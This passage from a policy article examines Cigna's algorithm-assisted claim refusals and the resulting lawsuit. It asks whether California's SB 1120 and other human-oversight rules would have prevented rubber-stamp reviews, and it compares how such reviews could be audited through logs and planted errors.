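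The investigation did not measure how many refusals were wrong, and in many cases the diagnosis may not have justified the test. It did describe one refusal, of a blood test for the Maryland physician Nick van Terheyden, that an outside reviewer overturned. Cigna could not have reliably counted the wrong refusals from appeals, because it expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, according to one of its documents.

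Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. On 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. He found it plausible that Cigna broke the terms of its plans by relying on the algorithm, because the plan documents said a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether Cigna had acted unlawfully.

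### Would California's law have stopped it?

California passed SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in September 2024, and the law took effect on 1 January 2025. It forbids an AI system, algorithm or other software tool from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. Insurers can still let software approve claims.

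Allowing only clinicians to issue refusals would not have changed much at Cigna, because its doctors already signed them. California had also required a qualified professional for such refusals for more than twenty years. The more useful part of SB 1120 requires the clinician to review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. Cigna's description of PXDX as simple sorting would not exempt it, because the law covers any software tool.

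So a plan that ran the same process under SB 1120 would almost certainly break the law, but it might continue anyway. The law sets no minimum review time and does not require insurers to record how long each review takes. It allows the tools to be inspected, and an inspector who asked for the time records could find the problem in an afternoon. Otherwise, she might see only 300,000 refusals with a doctor's name on each. An insurer might also reclassify some refusals as coding errors and argue that these involve no judgement of medical necessity.

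The law also applies to only some of the health plans sold in California, while Cigna's 300,000 refusals came from across the country. Most Americans insured through work belong to plans that their employers fund themselves, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules. SB 1120 might therefore have slowed the refusals only for some Californians.

### What each rule asks of the reviewer

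| | ICO draft guidance | California privacy regulations | SB 1120 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Before every decision takes effect | In the decision | For every refusal on medical grounds | Oversight suited to the use |
| Authority | To change the decision | To make or change the decision | The clinician decides | Ability to intervene |
| Competence | Understands the system | Can interpret its output | Competent in the clinical issue | Trained to operate the system |
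| Time | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
| Information beyond the output | The data and factors behind the decision | Any other relevant information | Provider's advice and patient's history | Not specified |

LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London's local authorities, comes closest to addressing how long review lasts. It says that review should be "timely", but this refers to when review happens.

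Presence is the easiest of these to check, using a log of who released each decision and when. Cigna's records would have passed this check. An inspector can also check formal authority by reading job descriptions and seeing whether the software lets a reviewer change the result. It is harder to establish whether managers would let reviewers use that authority, as some managers in the Polish job centres did not. An inspector would have to interview staff and find out what happened to those who disagreed.

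Training certificates show that reviewers attended a course, but planted errors test whether they are competent to find mistakes. Those errors should test knowledge of both the subject and the tool, including where the tool might fail. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim distinguish these two kinds of knowledge in an article for the privacy association IAPP. The British draft stresses knowledge of the tool, while SB 1120 stresses medical knowledge. A cardiologist who meets the Californian standard may not know that the software misreads a certain billing code, and a clerk trained on the model may not know housing law well enough to see that a refusal is wrong.

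Time records can show that a review was inadequate, but not that it was good. A doctor who spends a second on a claim has not read the patient's history, but one who spends five minutes may have been doing something else. Logs of whether a reviewer opened independent information have the same limit. They can show that a clerk never opened the payslip. If she did open it, only a blind second review or an audit with fresh evidence can show whether she reached her own view or looked for reasons to agree with the model.

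Regulators could check the logs first, which takes little work and exposes the worst cases, and use planted errors where the logs show no obvious problem. None of the four rules sets a minimum catch rate. If a regulator responded to a case like Cigna's by requiring 30 seconds per claim, an insurer could comply by having its software disable the approval button for 30 seconds. The average review time would rise from 1.2 seconds to 30, but a doctor who still opened no files would miss the same planted errors.
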